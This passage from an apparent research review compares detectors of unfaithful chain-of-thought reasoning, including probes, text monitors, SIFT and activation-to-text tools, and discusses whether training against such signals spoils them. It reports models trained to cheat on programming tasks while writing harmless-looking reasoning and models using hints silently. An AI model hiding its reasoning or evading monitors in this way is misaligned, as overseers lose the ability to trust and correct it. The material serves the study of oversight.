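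On six of the nine tasks, the best of the simpler methods beat the best text monitor, but the comparison favours methods that learn from examples. On the first task, the probes trained on 46,160 examples, while the text monitors got a handful or none. Some monitors were also strongly biased. One that saw no examples and had to answer yes or no predicted in 97% of cases that the model was about to stop, when it was about to stop in only 50%. For these reasons, Ivanova and colleagues do not claim that probes are better than language models at monitoring.

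The task with the professor's opinion is closest to an audit for unfaithful reasoning. The familiar data were mostly moral dilemmas, and the new data were questions about physical common sense. The figures are g-mean², adjusted for answers that the model would have given anyway:

| Detector | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Text monitor without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
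| Attention-pooling probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

An auditor who chose a detector by its score on familiar data would have picked the text monitor, but the probe did much better on the new questions. The size of the probe's lead is uncertain, though, because the 1,196 responses in the new set answer only 20 questions.

The probe's success did not extend to the task with a user's opinion, where detectors were trained on moral judgements about Reddit posts and tested on questions about sarcasm. On the Reddit data, a simple probe scored 0.81 and a text monitor with examples scored 0.83, but both fell to about chance on the sarcasm questions. Their AUROCs fell less, so much of the failure came from thresholds that no longer suited the scores.

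The entropy of the answers that the researchers forced the model to give after every sentence by itself reached an AUROC of 0.83 on this task. An unsure model is probably easier to sway, so this measure can identify answers that are open to influence, but it doesn't show that the user's opinion influenced a particular answer.

### What the word counts imply

The word-count method, TF-IDF, ignores word order and meaning. It gives each word in a text a weight that is high if the word is frequent there and rare elsewhere. In its simplest form:

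weight = count in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

Suppose "professor" appears three times in one text and in 10 of 1,000 texts overall. Its weight is 3 × log 100, or about 13.8. A word that appears in every text, such as "the", has a weight of zero. Logistic regression then learns to predict the label from these weights.

Word counts, which use only the text, also often beat the text monitor. In those cases, the monitor missed useful evidence in the text, so the fair comparison for a probe is with a text classifier trained on the same examples. The attention-pooling probe clearly beat word counts on new data about the professor's opinion, but a text classifier that accounted for meaning might have narrowed the gap.

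*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares probes with text classifiers on security reasoning by DeepSeek-14B. Both were trained to detect whether the reasoning contained a given step, and they did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. Relative to the text classifiers, the probes did no better on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by a larger model, DeepSeek-70B, so they may only have detected what the model was reading. However, the comparison favours the text classifiers because the labels record whether a step appears in the text.

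### Testing detectors under distribution shift

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six faithfulness detectors under distribution shifts, which are changes in the kind of data a detector receives. The test used 14,996 pieces of reasoning built from 750 questions. The shifts included a new subject, a new model and a new language, with Turkish alongside English.

Their own detector, SIFT, follows a model's hidden states through the layers and through the text. It measures how much they change, how early the final answer becomes readable and how steady the attention pattern is. Training penalises rules that work under only some conditions. SIFT can also decline to judge reasoning that looks unlike its training data. The AUROCs were:

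| Detector | Familiar data | New subject | New model | New language | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the hint | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Behaviour and internals together | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Attention stability | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
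| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The detector that did best on familiar data did worst on a new subject. SIFT did best in a new language, despite doing worst on familiar data. The paper gives 0.16 as the largest drop for attention stability, but its own scores show a drop of 0.29, from 0.77 to 0.48.

Mohammad and colleagues also measured how often a detector changed its verdict after a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase. A high AUROC doesn't prevent this. Let *m* be the distance between a score and the threshold, and *b* the distance that an edit moves the score, up or down with equal chance. A verdict changes only if the score is close enough to the threshold and moves towards it:

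share of verdicts that change = ½ × P(|m| ≤ b)

If scores follow a bell curve centred on the threshold and an edit moves each score by half a standard deviation, 38% of scores are close enough to the threshold to cross it, and half of those move towards it. About 19% of verdicts therefore change, however well the detector ranks the cases overall.

In the experiment, SIFT changed 10% of its verdicts, while the other detectors changed 25% to 31%. But SIFT gave no verdict on 51% of the cases, and skipping uncertain cases can make any detector look steadier. When required to judge every case, SIFT got 32% of its verdicts wrong, compared with 20% when it judged only the 45% of cases that suited it best.

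The paper scores each detector by taking the harmonic mean of its steadiness and sensitivity and multiplying it by its coverage, the share of cases it judges. Sensitivity is the share of real changes in faithfulness that a detector's verdict follows. SIFT's reported score is 0.72, compared with 0.71 for the average of four copies of a simpler detector. When both judged 70% of cases, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.21). These scores need checking, because applying the paper's formula to SIFT's published steadiness, sensitivity and coverage gives about 0.40, lower than for any of the other five detectors.

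Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80% of the unsteadiness to the random starting point of each detector's training, but their figures support this only for attention stability (82%). For the other five detectors, the random start accounts for 27% to 30%, so most of the unsteadiness comes from the edits themselves. Averaging several copies of a detector would remove some of the unsteadiness caused by the random start but little of what the edits cause.

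SIFT also performed worse on models it wasn't trained on. After training on one model, its average AUROC was 0.76 on that model and 0.58 on others. Training on four models raised the average on other models to 0.65. An auditor would therefore need new labelled cases, and probably a new detector, for each new model.

### Models trained into silence

A detector that once worked can also fail when the model changes. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, studied open models that had learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating on programming tasks. The text monitor no longer caught the cheating, but probes that read the models' activations during the reasoning still caught most of it.

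This is direct evidence that a nonverbal signal can still work when the written reasoning fails. But recall alone isn't enough for an auditor, because a probe that flagged every response would have perfect recall. The result justifies relying on the probe only if the probe also cleared most honest solutions.

In *Believe it or Not*, presented at the same workshop, Singhal and Kumar trained a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to use hints silently. It answered 98% of multiple-choice questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned a hint in its reasoning.

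They examined the retrained Gemma with transcoders, which approximate a model's internal computation with simpler features. The transcoders were trained on the original Gemma, so a poor fit to the retrained model indicated that retraining had added something new. The fit was worst in layers 20 to 23. Two features were active in the retrained model on every prompt tested, but never in the original.

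The transcoders showed that the model had changed, but not that it was using hints. Training had also changed the format of its answers, and the part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change. The pattern of change was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints (correlation 0.971). Singhal and Kumar regard this as proof of a general hiding mechanism, but a format change shared by both conditions could produce the same correlation.

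The plain comparison of accuracy with and without hints did reveal the dependence, by 60 percentage points.

Training may also partly reverse a model's silence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started from a model whose reasoning let a text monitor catch less than 2% of the most common kind of cheating on programming problems. In one setting, further training raised this to 42.4%, still less than half. The increase was not simply due to the model switching to kinds of cheating that were easier to catch. The new reasoning was also more useful. When the original model wrote its code from that reasoning, 47.6% of its solutions were fully correct, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning.

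### Turning activations into text

A probe produces a score, which doesn't explain itself. Several newer tools describe an activation in words, so that an auditor could read what the model left out. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested three of them:

- A natural language autoencoder has two parts. One writes an English description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description.
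- An Activation Oracle is a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations.
- The logit lens needs no training. It treats an activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the words it would make most likely.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if its descriptions of them are false. Suppose its first part always wrote "guessed" instead of "calculated", and vice versa. The second part could learn the swap and rebuild every activation just as well, but a human reader would be misled each time. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out.

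In the test, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with hints but wrote no reasoning. The hint had changed the answer in half of the cases, and in the other half it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A text monitor read a tool's description and judged whether the hint had caused the answer or the answer was the model's own.

Some monitors can do well without using the description, so Denamganaï also gave each one a description from a different case. The score with the wrong description is the floor:

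gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the floor is 0.60 and the right description raises the score to 0.70, the gain is 25%. No monitor gained more than 8% with any of the three tools. The autoencoders' 1,095 descriptions were about the question and its topic, and none mentioned a hint.

Yet a linear probe on the same activations separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87. These figures alone are not conclusive. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a detector that used only the right answers would have scored 0.82 on one of the two question sets. Denamganaï therefore also tested Qwen on questions it got wrong without the hint, where the right answers could not help a detector. On these questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, with a wide interval of 0.67 to 0.96.

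The experiment tested only one way of using each tool, at a single position in the prompt chosen because the probe did well there. The Activation Oracle was available only for Gemma, and its only instruction was "Describe this text." It might have done better if asked directly whether the hint had mattered. For now, a probe trained on hint cases is the better detector of a hint's influence, even though its output is only a number.

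### Would training on a signal spoil it?

If a probe can detect omissions, a developer could reward the model for reasoning that agrees with the probe. Many safety researchers have warned against this. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum post from February 2026, repeats the standard objection that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. The model may score better on whatever the technique measures while the problem moves to parts of the model that nobody understands. Even if the technique keeps working, it is no longer an independent test of the training.

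Goodfire, the company that the post criticises, wants to use interpretability to predict what a model would learn from each piece of training data, and to intervene if it would learn the wrong thing. It argues that checking a model only after training is like driving by the rear-view mirror. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes a more modest case. Its author does not know whether using internals in training would benefit the strongest models, and expects it to be hard to do with them, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. Several safety groups already work on it.

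There is some evidence for each side. In Google's accidental run, penalizing the reasoning text made it less informative, which is consistent with the objection. The results for the cheating models described at the ICML workshop are also consistent with it, since the text monitor used in their training stopped working while the probes not used in training kept working.

The best evidence for the other side comes from Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They trained probes to detect how three models with eight or nine billion parameters reached their answers, and measured how often the written reasoning matched what the probes detected. When the probe indicated that a misleading hint had influenced the model, Llama and Gemma acknowledged the hint only 23% to 29% of the time.

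They then trained the models with a reward for both correct answers and agreement with the probe. With the best training method for each task and model, agreement rose by an average of 25.5% in relative terms, for example from 0.60 to about 0.75, without a loss of accuracy. The improvement came about in two ways:

- On the hint questions, and on factual questions that needed two steps, the models learned to report what they were already doing.
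- On multiplication, the models changed what they were doing. Before training, they often wrote out the steps but recalled the answer directly. Afterwards, their answers depended more on the written steps.

The gains carried over between the first two tasks, but not between those and multiplication.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with a probe could raise its score without making its reasoning more faithful. Hong and colleagues repeated the measurements with tools not used in the training and found gains there too. For the hint questions, they checked whether adding the hint changed the answer, which doesn't depend on the probe. This is good evidence that the training did more than increase agreement with the probe. But the probes were right only 83% to 91% of the time, so some of the reward went to inaccurate reports. Much longer training on larger models might also give a different result.

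The direction of the training pressure probably matters too. Hong and colleagues rewarded a model for admitting an influence, whereas a penalty for suspicious text rewards it for leaving the influence out. In either case, developers need to keep at least one signal out of training so they can check whether the others still work. They also need to avoid using that signal to choose between finished models. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one that looks best on the reserved signal, its good result is partly due to selection.
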